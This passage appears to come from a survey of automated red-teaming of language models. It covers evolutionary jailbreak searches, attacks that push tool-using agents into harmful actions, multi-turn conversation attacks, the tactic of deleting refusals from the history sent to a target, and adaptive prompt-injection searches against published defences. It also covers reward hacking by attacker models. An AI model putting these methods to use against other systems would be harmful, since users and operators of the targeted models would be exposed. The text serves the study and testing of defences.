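The 0.3% figure comes from 300 test prompts that the same search had produced against the old model, using the same categories and the same attacker. It shows that the fine-tuned model learned to resist that kind of prompt. The 39% figure comes from the second search, which could adapt to the new model and found many more failures within the same 100 categories. Training had made the model harder to attack, but the first 15 archives were far from a complete list of its possible failures. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that more rounds of searching and training would help further, though they didn't test this.

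A simpler defence, which required no training, was to add the original Llama 2 instructions telling the model to be safe as well as helpful. This also cut the success rate of a new search, to 51%, but it made the model refuse some harmless questions, which is why Meta had withdrawn the instructions.

Meta also used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models, according to Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024).

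### RainbowPlus: many prompts per cell

MAP-Elites has become a common tool for finding attacks, and Nasr and colleagues use it against published defences. The original grid limits a run to 100 final prompts, however many good ones it finds. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. The attacker writes 20 candidates per iteration, a filter removes those that are too similar, and the program keeps every remaining prompt that scores above 0.6. The score is the probability that a small version of Llama Guard labels the reply unsafe. RainbowPlus gives up pairwise judging because comparing every candidate with every prompt already in a cell would take too long once cells hold many prompts.

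RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts in 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral. In one comparison, the best RainbowPlus prompts from each cell succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 54% for those from Rainbow Teaming.

It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the new design. In these tests, Rainbow Teaming succeeded only 3% to 14% of the time on Gemma 2 and 36% to 47% on Llama 3.1, far below what Samvelyan and colleagues reported for other models. This is probably partly because the attacker model had 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The final judge was also a larger version of the classifier that had guided RainbowPlus's search, and Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment with scores suggests that this would inflate RainbowPlus's results.

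Dang and colleagues also compared RainbowPlus with nine other methods on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. They counted a request as a success if any prompt derived from it worked. RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81.1% across 12 models, and the next best method, AutoDAN-Turbo, averaged 77.2%. Ten of the models were open models with about 7 billion parameters, and the other two were from OpenAI. RainbowPlus succeeded on 29% of requests against GPT-4o Mini and 6% against GPT-4.1 Nano, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 27% and 21%.

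### T-MAP: attacks on agents

An agent that agrees to a harmful request may still fail to carry it out, because it calls the wrong tool or gets an error. *T-MAP* (2026) adapts MAP-Elites to this problem. It attacks agents connected to tools such as email, Slack, a web browser and a file system by sending them user requests for harmful actions. The archive has eight risk categories and eight attack styles. Each cell stores a prompt and its *trajectory*, the record of what the agent did in response.

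The judge sorts trajectories into four levels: the agent refused, it tried but hit an error, it completed part of the harmful task, or it completed all of it. A new prompt replaces the current prompt in a cell if its trajectory reaches a higher level. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two trajectories to decide which prompt to keep.

T-MAP also learns from the trajectories in two ways. Before each rewrite, a language model explains why the parent succeeded and why the prompt in the destination cell failed, and the attacker receives both explanations. T-MAP also keeps a graph that records, for every pair of tools, how often calling one after the other has worked or failed, and why. If searching a mailbox and then forwarding a message tends to work but another sequence keeps producing errors, the attacker can write prompts that lead the agent towards the first.

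Across five tool environments, with GPT-5-mini as the main target and 300 prompts per environment, T-MAP got the agent to complete the whole harmful task for 57.8% of the cells on average. A version of Rainbow Teaming's evolution that didn't use trajectories reached 32.5%. T-MAP's advantage came only partly from avoiding refusals. The agent refused 12.5% of T-MAP's prompts and 23.1% of the simpler search's, but among the prompts it did not refuse, T-MAP's still led to a completed task more often, about 66% of the time compared with 42%. Removing the graph of tool calls raised the share of attacks that ended in errors from 11% to 20%.

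T-MAP also beat the simpler search on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 models, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused relatively often. All tests ran in sandboxes. Real deployments often add permission checks and ask the user for confirmation, so attacks could succeed less often there.

### Is the diversity real?

An attacker could fill most of the grid by presenting the same series of tool calls in different styles, as T-MAP notes about its own archive. T-MAP therefore also counted the distinct sequences of tool calls that completed a harmful task, and found an average of 21.8 per environment, compared with 12.8 for the simpler search. Its attacks succeeded in 57.8% of the 64 cells, or about 37, so many of the successful cells must share a sequence with another. Some of these may still be different attacks, since the same tools can send very different emails.

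When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check that drops near-copies of the parent, the success rate rose from 92% to 99% because the search reused its best prompts in many cells. They measured variety with *self-BLEU*, which averages how much each prompt's wording overlaps with that of the other prompts. A score of 1 would mean identical prompts. Without the check, self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79, so the grid alone had not kept the prompts different.

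Self-BLEU compares only words, so it misses that "What colour is a ripe tomato?" and "Name the shade of mature tomatoes" are the same attack, because they share almost no wording. Researchers therefore also use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measure how far apart the lists are. The two tomato questions would be close together by this measure, but prompts about different subjects can be far apart even when they exploit the same weakness in the target.

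Such measures can also take a lot of computing on large sets. Dang and colleagues report that RainbowPlus matches Rainbow Teaming's variety while producing about 100 times as many prompts. But they measured variety on only one prompt per cell, because comparing thousands of prompts with each other would have taken too much computing. Their result therefore doesn't show how varied the other 10,000 or so prompts are.

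A deeper limitation is that the grid contains only categories that someone thought of in advance. If a model fails in a way that fits none of the ten attack styles, the search has no cell for it. Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both acknowledge this. Newer grids can be larger but still have this problem. The one in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) has three dimensions, but its six attack strategies and six text encodings are still fixed in advance.

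### Letting the groups form by themselves

Another approach lets the search form its own groups instead of using a grid. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) began as an evolutionary search for prompts that draw toxic replies. Early versions with a fixed population size quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic replies. Shelar and Desell then let the population grow, keeping prompts according to how their scores compared with the best so far, so that one successful topic could not crowd out the rest.

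In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), the same two researchers added *species*, groups of similar prompts. Each species has a leader, its highest-scoring member. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, where it may help form a new species. Closeness depends mostly on the meaning of the prompts and partly on how a classifier rated the replies. The program chooses parents by species, so that several groups can evolve side by side. Over five runs, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the prompts covered more topics with species. A follow-up, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), describes each species as a distinct attack strategy.

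A later and larger study casts doubt on that description. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared four ways of forming species with a search that had none. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, was both attacker and target. The fitness of a prompt $p$ was

$$f(p) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the target answers} \\ 0.85\,s & \text{if the target refuses} \end{cases}$$

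where $s$ is the score, between 0 and 1, that OpenAI's moderation tool gives the reply for illicit content. A reply counts as a refusal if it is short and matches one of 78 fixed patterns. A reply that scores 0.60 is therefore worth 0.51 if it looks like a refusal. The penalty is mild, so the search discourages such prompts without eliminating them.

The four versions combined two measures of similarity with two rules for grouping. The measures were the distance between embeddings and *inference*, in which a language model estimates whether each prompt implies the other. The leader rule worked much as before. The chain rule put two prompts in the same species if a series of close neighbours connected them, even if the two were not close to each other. Every version started from the same 50 prompts and ran ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. The table gives medians over those runs.

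| Similarity and grouping rule | Species at the end | Mean fitness of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leaders | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Inference, leaders | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Inference, chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | 0.60 |

The chain rule appears to produce fitter prompts than the leader rule, but runs varied so much that the 95% intervals for the difference include zero. Shelar and Desell therefore don't claim that the chain rule is better.

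The results on variety are less encouraging. Shelar and Desell measured the average difference in meaning among the 50 fittest prompts, using an embedding model that was not used to form the species. This diversity fell during the search in every version, even those that kept dozens of species alive. Neither grouping rule consistently slowed the decline, and versions with more species did not consistently have more varied top prompts.

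The number of species depends heavily on how one defines similarity. With inference and chains, nearly all the grouped prompts ended up in a single species. In an earlier test on 3,139 saved prompts, about 81% of the prompts that this combination grouped were off-topic for their species, compared with 2% for embeddings and chains. A few intermediate prompts had linked prompts on unrelated subjects into the same species.

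Yet the two versions with chains had the same median fitness, 0.80, and the difference between their results was visible only in the prompts themselves. With embeddings, 21 species had a best prompt that scored above 0.9, and these species covered 20 topics. With inference, 70 prompts that belonged to no species scored above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics, and the researchers linked 34 of them to one starting prompt about breaking into databases. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting fitness, population structure, differences in meaning and topic coverage together.

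Even the count of topics has a limit similar to the grid's. The topic labels came from the 50 starting prompts, which the researchers drew from existing datasets of harmful questions. The count therefore measures how many of those topics remained after the search, not whether the search found a kind of failure missing from the datasets.

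## X-Teaming: four AI agents that plan and run a conversation

The searches described so far mostly look for a single message that makes the target fail. An attacker that holds a conversation can instead start with harmless topics and move gradually towards the forbidden one, as human testers often do, so that each message looks innocent on its own. X-Teaming, a 2025 program from the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Washington and three other institutions, divides this work among four AI agents. Its predecessors PAIR and TAP, both from 2023, each use a single attacker model.

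### PAIR and TAP

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which runs the basic attack loop on one prompt at a time. After each failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The target never sees the earlier attempts. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests to Vicuna, with an average of 10 queries per success, and on 48% of requests to GPT-4, but on none to Claude 2. Successes were most likely on the first or second try. Further refinement helped less and less, and with more than 50 tries the attacker tended to get stuck in a loop. Chao and colleagues therefore favored fresh starts over long refinement, giving PAIR 30 separate starts of up to three tries each.

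TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) adds tree search to PAIR. In *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the attacker writes four variations of each prompt. An evaluator model discards off-topic variations before they reach the target, then scores the target's replies to the rest. The ten best prompts go into the next round. On 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded 84% of the time and PAIR 44%, and TAP used fewer than half as many queries. Without branching, TAP's success rate fell to 48%, even though the researchers ran this version 40 times per request and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked.

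That result suggests that building on the best attempts works better than plain repetition, but the comparison was probably unfair to repetition. The version without branching averaged only 33 queries per request. Even if it spent all of them on the requests where it failed, the 40 repetitions would have averaged fewer than two queries each on those requests, although each repetition could run for ten rounds. Many repetitions must have ended early, presumably because an unbranched search has to stop when its only prompt is off-topic.

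### The four roles

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, split the attacker's job into planning, writing, scoring and rewriting.

Before the conversation starts, the *planner* takes a request that the target should refuse and writes 50 plans in five batches. It receives the earlier batches as input so that it can avoid repeating them. Each plan outlines a whole conversation, step by step, from a neutral opening to the forbidden request. By default, the program picks ten of the 50 at random and runs them.

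The *attacker* writes the messages. For each one, it receives the current step of the plan, the conversation so far and the scores of the target's earlier replies.

The *verifier* scores every reply from 1 to 5. A refusal or an irrelevant answer gets 1, and full compliance gets 5.

The *prompt optimizer* runs when a reply scores lower than the reply at the previous step. It uses TextGrad, a method in which a language model writes a criticism of a text, and that criticism guides the revision in place of a numerical gradient.

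In the main experiments, two models filled the four roles, with different instructions for each role. GPT-4o was the planner and verifier, and Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was the attacker and optimizer.

### How a conversation proceeds

After each reply, the verifier's score determines what happens next.

- If the score is 5, the attack has succeeded and the conversation ends.
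- If the score is below 5 but no lower than at the previous step, the attacker moves on to the next step of the plan.
- If the score has fallen, the optimizer rewrites the message and the target answers again, up to four times. If no rewrite brings the score back up, the program keeps the best version and moves on.
- If the plan runs out before any reply scores 5, the planner adds further steps. It may not change the earlier ones.

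A conversation can have at most seven exchanges, and rewrites count towards this limit.

Suppose the target is the chatbot that must never name a colour, and the plan's three steps are gardening, fruit trees, and a label for a tin of paint. The conversation might go like this.

| Exchange | Message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 1, gardening | 2 |
| 2 | Step 2, fruit trees | 3 |
| 3 | Step 3, the paint label | 1 |
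| 4 | Step 3, rewritten by the optimizer | 4 |
| 5 | Step 4, added by the planner | 5 |

The target refuses to write the label and the score falls from 3 to 1, so the optimizer rewrites the message. The new version scores 4, high enough to move on, but the plan has no steps left. The planner adds a fourth step, and the target names a colour with two exchanges left. In the history the attacker works from, the rewritten version of step 3 replaces the original.

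A request counts as a success if any of its conversations reaches a 5. With ten plans of seven exchanges each, the attacker gets up to 70 exchanges per request.

### Results against models of 2024 and 2025

Rahman and colleagues tested X-Teaming on HarmBench and compared it with earlier attacks. The strongest of these was ActorAttack, which also spreads an attack over several turns. The success rates are the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

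| Target | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, larger budget | 96.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, larger budget | 67.9% | 66.5% |

PAIR, which doesn't hold a conversation with the target, succeeded on 39% of requests to GPT-4o and 3% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

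X-Teaming could run all 50 plans against both Claude models, with ten exchanges and five rewrites each, or up to 500 exchanges per request. Successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took an average of 11 plans, compared with 1.3 for DeepSeek V3. Even with the larger budget, X-Teaming did only slightly better than ActorAttack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much easier to attack.

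These models are all old, and the success rates don't carry over to later ones. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran X-Teaming against newer models with a fixed budget. X-Teaming succeeded on 32.7% of requests to GPT-5 and 3.1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since replaced both models.

The original rates also depend on GPT-4o's judgement, since it serves as the verifier, which both steers the conversation and decides whether the attack has succeeded. It agreed with HarmBench's own classifier 84.5% of the time and with Llama Guard 3 69.1% of the time. The verifier judged the large majority of requests successful, so most disagreements were presumably over replies that it counted as successes but the other judge did not. Rahman and colleagues point out that HarmBench's classifier agrees with people 93.2% of the time, which makes it the better check of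 the two.

X-Teaming's conversations can also serve as training data. The researchers collected about 30,000 of them and replaced the harmful replies in the successful ones with refusals. Adding part of this set to the training data of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reduced X-Teaming's success rate against the model from 79.2% to 40.9%. ActorAttack's success rate fell only from 21.4% to 18.2%, so the training helped mostly against the kind of attack that produced the data. The model's score on a test of school mathematics also dropped, from 70% to 63%.

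### Teamwork or extra tries

Unlike PAIR, X-Teaming holds conversations, divides the work among agents, and can try up to ten plans per request, or 50 for the Claude models. Its success could come from any of these differences.

The researchers varied the number of plans, exchanges and rewrites in tests on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that had extra training against multi-turn attacks. With the optimizer switched off, the success rate rose from 70.7% with 10 plans to 97.6% with 40, and 50 plans did no better. If each batch of 10 plans had an independent 70.7% chance of success, four batches would succeed about 99% of the time, so the additional plans worked much like additional attempts.

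With ten plans, allowing the optimizer up to two rewrites also raised the success rate from 70.7% to 97.6%. Extra plans could therefore make up for the lack of an optimizer, at least on this target. The optimizer was also seldom needed on most targets. Successful attacks on GPT-4o, for example, used an average of 0.38 rewrites.

Conversation length made the largest difference. With ten plans and no optimizer, the success rate rose from 19.5% at two exchanges to 92.7% at eight, then dropped to 87.8% at ten.

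These figures are all consistent with a test set of 41 requests, where each request counts for 2.4 percentage points, so small gaps between them mean little. What appears to be the same configuration scored 90.2% in one experiment and 95.1% in another. More importantly, none of the experiments tested a single agent doing all four jobs, so they can't show what dividing the work adds.

MT-JailBench does more to separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts: a strategy, a way of writing prompts, a way of rewriting them, a judge, and rules for when to continue, retry or start again. They could then give every attack the same budget and swap one part at a time.

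The most useful comparison is with Crescendo, an older attack with no planner. Its attacker model follows one fixed strategy, moving the conversation a little closer to the goal with each message and adapting to the target's replies. The table shows success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, first with up to 50 exchanges per request, then with at most 10 exchanges and no fresh starts.

| Target | X-Teaming, 50 | X-Teaming, 10 | Crescendo, 50 | Crescendo, 10 |
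|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 71.7% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 | 56.6% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 89.9% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.6% | 45.3% | 61.0% | 57.9% |

X-Teaming was well ahead with the large budget. With the small one, its success rates fell by 16 to 31 percentage points, and it did worse than Crescendo on every target except GPT-5. Crescendo's rates changed by at most about five points. Much of X-Teaming's lead therefore came from being able to abandon a failing plan and start another.

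Measured success rates also depend on the judge. The benchmark uses three judges, and when a success required all three to agree, X-Teaming's rate on GPT-4o with the large budget fell from 87.9% to 72.6%. The rate for the Foot-in-the-Door attack, which originally came with a more lenient judge, fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. With the small budget and all three judges, Crescendo succeeded more often than X-Teaming on GPT-4o (67.3% versus 59.8%) and on both Llama models, but X-Teaming succeeded more often on GPT-5 (25.2% versus 18.3%).

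Zhang and colleagues then changed parts of Crescendo to see how they affected its success. Success fell most when they replaced its way of writing prompts with another attack's. Changing the rewriting method and the control rules had smaller effects. The other three attacks may have done worse because they prepare their messages in advance, whereas Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the target's last reply.

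They also tested whether the attacker needs a planner. One version used X-Teaming's pool of plans, with a different plan for each run. The other used Crescendo's single strategy and relied on randomness in the attacker's writing to make the runs differ. Both used X-Teaming's rewriting and control rules. The version with Crescendo's strategy reached a high success rate within a few runs. The version with X-Teaming's plans climbed more slowly, but the two were about equal after 15 runs.

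One reason may be that X-Teaming's plans lead to similar conversations. Rahman and colleagues report that the plans are much more varied than ActorAttack's, with an average difference in meaning of 0.70 versus 0.28. But varied plans can still produce similar messages. In MT-JailBench, X-Teaming's opening messages to the larger Llama model were slightly more varied than Crescendo's, with an average similarity of 0.76 versus 0.78. Over whole conversations, both averaged 0.78. The conversations may converge because they all build toward the same forbidden request.

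The other parts of X-Teaming were more effective. Zhang and colleagues combined X-Teaming's rewriting and control rules with Crescendo's prompt writing, and this hybrid succeeded more often than either original method on 19 of 21 targets. On GPT-5, it succeeded on 38.7% of requests, compared with 32.7% for X-Teaming and 25.2% for Crescendo. The exceptions were the two Claude models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of requests, the hybrid on 24.5% and X-Teaming on 3.1%.

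These results suggest that the planner is the most replaceable of the four agents, although it is what most distinguishes X-Teaming from earlier attacks. Scoring each reply and rewriting failed messages appear to help even at a fixed budget.

### Attackers that remember failed attempts

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning from each try helps an attacker beyond the benefit of having more tries, using an attacker that keeps notes on its failures.

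Their program, R³, has a judge that rates each reply from 0 to 100 for how much forbidden content it contains. If the rating doesn't beat the best so far, the program deletes the exchange, including any refusal, from the conversation that the target sees. It can do this because a program that uses a model over the internet usually sends the whole conversation with every new message. Another model adds what the attacker tried and why it failed to a short summary, and the attacker writes its next message from this summary instead of the full conversation. After too many rejections, the program accepts a turn anyway.

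The researchers compared four versions, each with up to 20 queries per run. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one of five runs succeeded. Each figure is an average over two sets of tasks, one with GPT-4o as the target and one with the smaller Llama 3.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Deletes failed exchanges and keeps a summary | 51.1% |
| Deletes them and passes the judge's explanation to the attacker | 48.3% |
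| Deletes them and remembers nothing | 36.1% |
| Never deletes an exchange | 35.6% |

Deleting failures without keeping a record of them was barely better than not deleting them. Keeping a record added 15 points with the same number of queries, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Most of the gain didn't require another agent, since giving the attacker the judge's explanation brought it within three points of the version in which a separate model maintained a summary.

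Novikova and colleagues also found that the judge's ratings were a poor guide to progress. On HarmBench, a rating above 20 made later success two to five times as likely, but higher ratings added little. Of the conversations that reached a rating of 80 or more without succeeding, 8.7% later succeeded, compared with 18.8% of those whose best rating was between 40 and 60. A very high rating is hard to beat, so the program kept rejecting new attempts until its budget ran out. X-Teaming also compares scores to decide what to do next, but it moves on even when a score only holds steady, so it should be less prone to this problem.

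The same study's comparisons of R³ with other attacks are less informative. With the larger of two attacker models, Crescendo succeeded on 6.7% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o in five runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 79.3% with ten exchanges. The two teams used different attacker models, judges and samples of requests, but a gap that large suggests R³ was compared with weak baselines. The study didn't include X-Teaming, and its targets were old models. It also left for later a comparison with an attacker that sends many separate prompts on the same budget.

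The finding about memory suggests a countermeasure. Novikova and colleagues propose that companies running chatbots keep their own record of refused exchanges, so that an attacker can't erase a refusal by leaving it out of the next request.

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained the attacker model itself to carry out multi-turn attacks. On AdvBench, its first attempt succeeded 80.1% of the time, averaged across three target models.

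On the current evidence, much of X-Teaming's success comes from extra tries, and some comes from good use of feedback. The number of agents seems to matter less. None of these studies tested this directly by giving one model all four jobs and the same number of exchanges.

### AutoRedTeamer: one agent gathers methods, another applies them

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work differently. Researchers keep publishing new attacks, and someone has to implement each one and decide when to use it. AutoRedTeamer gives these two jobs to separate agents.

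The first agent builds a library of attacks. It searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks and scores each paper on how novel its method is, how different it is from the attacks already in the library, and how well it reportedly works. It then proposes attacks to add, some taken directly from the papers and others combining their ideas. A language model writes the code for each proposal and tries it on a sample of HarmBench requests. If the attack succeeds on fewer than 30% of them, the agent revises the code. Attacks that pass go into the library.

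The second agent carries out the tests. Given a request or just a category of risk, it writes test prompts and applies attacks from the library to them, often several in sequence. It chooses the attacks using a memory of how often each attack and combination has worked, how many queries it took, and what succeeded on similar prompts. One judge scores the replies, and a separate check replaces prompts that have drifted from the original topic. AutoRISE, the 2026 system that rewrites its own attack program, also produces code, but it learns from its own results rather than from other people's papers.

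On 240 HarmBench requests, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% of the time against Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the next best method. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded 28% of the time, twice as often as the next best method, a jailbreak written by a human expert. Zhou and colleagues describe AutoRedTeamer as the most successful method on all four targets, but by their own figures AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4o (76% against 69%) and equally well on Mixtral. The four targets are also old models.

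AutoRedTeamer needed 82 queries to develop its new attacks, compared with about 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo. This saves queries for someone running the program, but the count excludes the experiments behind the papers from which AutoRedTeamer takes its ideas.

When Zhou and colleagues started AutoRedTeamer from 314 risk categories instead of specific requests, its prompts succeeded 90% of the time against a small Llama 3 model, compared with 21% for a human-curated set covering the same categories. But AutoRedTeamer could keep revising its prompts after seeing the target's replies, while the human-curated prompts were fixed.

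The clearest evidence of the first agent's contribution comes from a test on the larger Llama model. The agent added eight attacks to a library of four designed by people. The success rate was 75% with only the original four, 78% with only the eight additions, and 82% with all twelve. The additions therefore raised the success rate by about seven points, but they included published methods as well as the agent's own inventions, and the test didn't separate the two.

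## Evolutionary search against 500 human competitors

Most of the attacks described so far faced a model with no protection beyond its own training. A company can also add defences around a model, such as a filter that screens what the model reads. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against automated attackers and against more than 500 people in a contest. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

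Three of the defences change the prompt, three retrain the model, four add a filter, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The team used an evolutionary search and human attackers against eight of them, all meant to protect agents from prompt injection. It used mainly reinforcement learning against the other four.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Suppose the chatbot must never name a colour, and a company adds a filter that blocks every message containing the word "colour". A tester tries 50 old attacks that all use that word, and the filter blocks every one. The success rate is 0%, but a request to describe a sunset would still pass the filter.

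An *adaptive* attacker changes its approach to suit the defence and puts considerable effort into getting past it. The defender has to commit to a design first, and the attacker can then study it, hence the paper's title. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search a description of how the MELON defence worked, the search's success rate against a Llama 3.3 model rose from 76% to 95%.

They give two reasons to distrust fixed lists of attacks. First, the lists are short, so a defence can end up fitted to the known attacks. A system fitted to known cases is still partly useful in most of machine learning, but an attacker will look for the cases it doesn't cover. Second, real attacks are open-ended, so they will always include kinds that no list contains.

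The main test bed was *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces built for testing agents that read untrusted data. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, such as emailing a stranger, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. The designers did not intend AgentDojo to be a static test, but it comes with some ready-made attack texts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most designers of defences test against fixed texts like these.

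Nasr and colleagues ran one of the ready-made attacks and their own search on 80 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each succeeded against two models that are now old.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
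| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack failed on GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. Ma and colleagues found the same with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence. Testing only on such a model could produce a near-zero attack success rate for a defence that does nothing.

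The table also shows exceptions to the 90% headline figure. The search never got above 81% on GPT-5 Mini, and it reached only 71% against PIGuard on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. Small differences between rows mean little because the search's results vary a lot from run to run.

Some of the defences that resisted attacks also made Gemini much less useful. It completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defence, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. A filter that blocks this much legitimate material will also block some attacks.

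The results also don't show that every kind of defence fails. The team left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit fewer tasks and make agents less useful. Ma and colleagues used their own adaptive attacker to test several defences that restrict what an agent may do. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% on every type of user task. A fourth, CaMeL, was the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

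### How the search works

The evolutionary search has three parts: a controller, a mutator and a scorer.

The *controller* stores past attacks and selects which to build on. It keeps them in separate populations, called islands, so one successful idea is less likely to take over the search. It also keeps the best attacks, the elites, in a MAP-Elites grid like Rainbow Teaming's, but its cells represent ranges of length and diversity. The code comes from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of a Google DeepMind program that found better algorithms for multiplying matrices.

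The *mutator* is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which works with eight sampled candidates at a time. Its standing instructions describe the attacker's goal and the actions the agent should take. Each new request adds some elite and some random past attacks, with their scores and feedback. Unlike AutoDAN's rewording step, the mutator therefore has feedback on why an attack failed when it writes the next version.

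The *scorer* places each new attack in the simulated workplace, runs the agent and collects its output. Another language model, the critic, provides written feedback and a score from 1 to 10, which only guide the search. AgentDojo's own program checks what the agent did to determine whether the attack succeeded. In X-Teaming, by contrast, the same model guided the conversation and judged whether the attack succeeded.

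The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The median number of queries before the first success was 13 against Gemini with no defence. The highest median was 110, against GPT-5 Mini protected by MELON.

Nasr and colleagues do not think the choice of evolutionary algorithm has much effect. They tried two, the one with islands and a grid and a simpler one with a single pool of candidates. The first did better in a few settings, so they used it for the remaining experiments without tuning it. Two algorithms are a small sample, but the program that Ma and colleagues built also supports this view. It has no islands, grid or explicit crossover. A language model looks at a ranking of past attacks, writes a diagnosis of why they worked or failed, and writes one new attack. It repeats this six times.

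Ma and colleagues compared their program with four earlier automated attacks on GPT-4o-mini, giving each the same number of trials. Their program beat all four against every defence except DRIFT, where it lost, and ROPE, where it tied with one of them. In both searches, much of the success probably comes from the language model that writes the attacks, and less from the bookkeeping around it. Ma and colleagues expect their program to become more effective as that model improves.

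### Why a yes-or-no score is not enough

Nasr and colleagues rejected the simplest scorer, which would report only whether an attack succeeded, because it would make the evolutionary search essentially random. The program would have no way to choose between failed attacks, as in the toy example with the sunset prompt.

Suppose an attack works only if it gets three things right, and a random rewrite has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of them. All three come together once in 1,000 rewrites. A search that sees only yes or no will therefore need 1,000 tries on average, and it has a 55% chance of succeeding within 800:

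$$1 - 0.999^{800} \approx 0.55$$

If the score goes up with each thing the attack gets right, the search can keep a partial success and work on what is missing. Finding the three things one at a time takes about 30 tries on average. A real critic is less reliable, but even a rough measure of progress can save many queries.

AutoDAN gets its graded scores from log-probabilities, but Nasr and colleagues didn't find these useful for their search. One likely reason is that getting an agent to agree isn't enough for a prompt injection to succeed. *Learning to Inject*, a paper on the same problem, explains that the attack has to make the agent call a specific tool with the correct details, which randomly chosen texts almost never do.

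*Learning to Inject* gets a graded score by comparing each candidate with the best one so far. Ma and colleagues instead try each attack while the agent works on several user requests and count the successes, so an attack that works for five requests ranks above one that works for only one, perhaps by chance. This is also more realistic, since an attacker who plants text on a web page doesn't know what the next user will ask.

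### Attackers that exploit their own scorer

A graded score guides the search, but raising it doesn't always produce a real attack. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they used reinforcement learning against StruQ, one of the retrained models. The reward depended on the probability the target assigned to a chosen string. The attacker could choose both the string and the prompt around it, and it soon learned to repeat the string many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so the reward rose, but the high scores didn't measure how well StruQ resists attacks.

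This is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. AutoDAN's fitness function has a similar flaw, since it gives the maximum score to a response that opens by agreeing, even if nothing useful follows. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it trains the attacker to produce the trick reliably.

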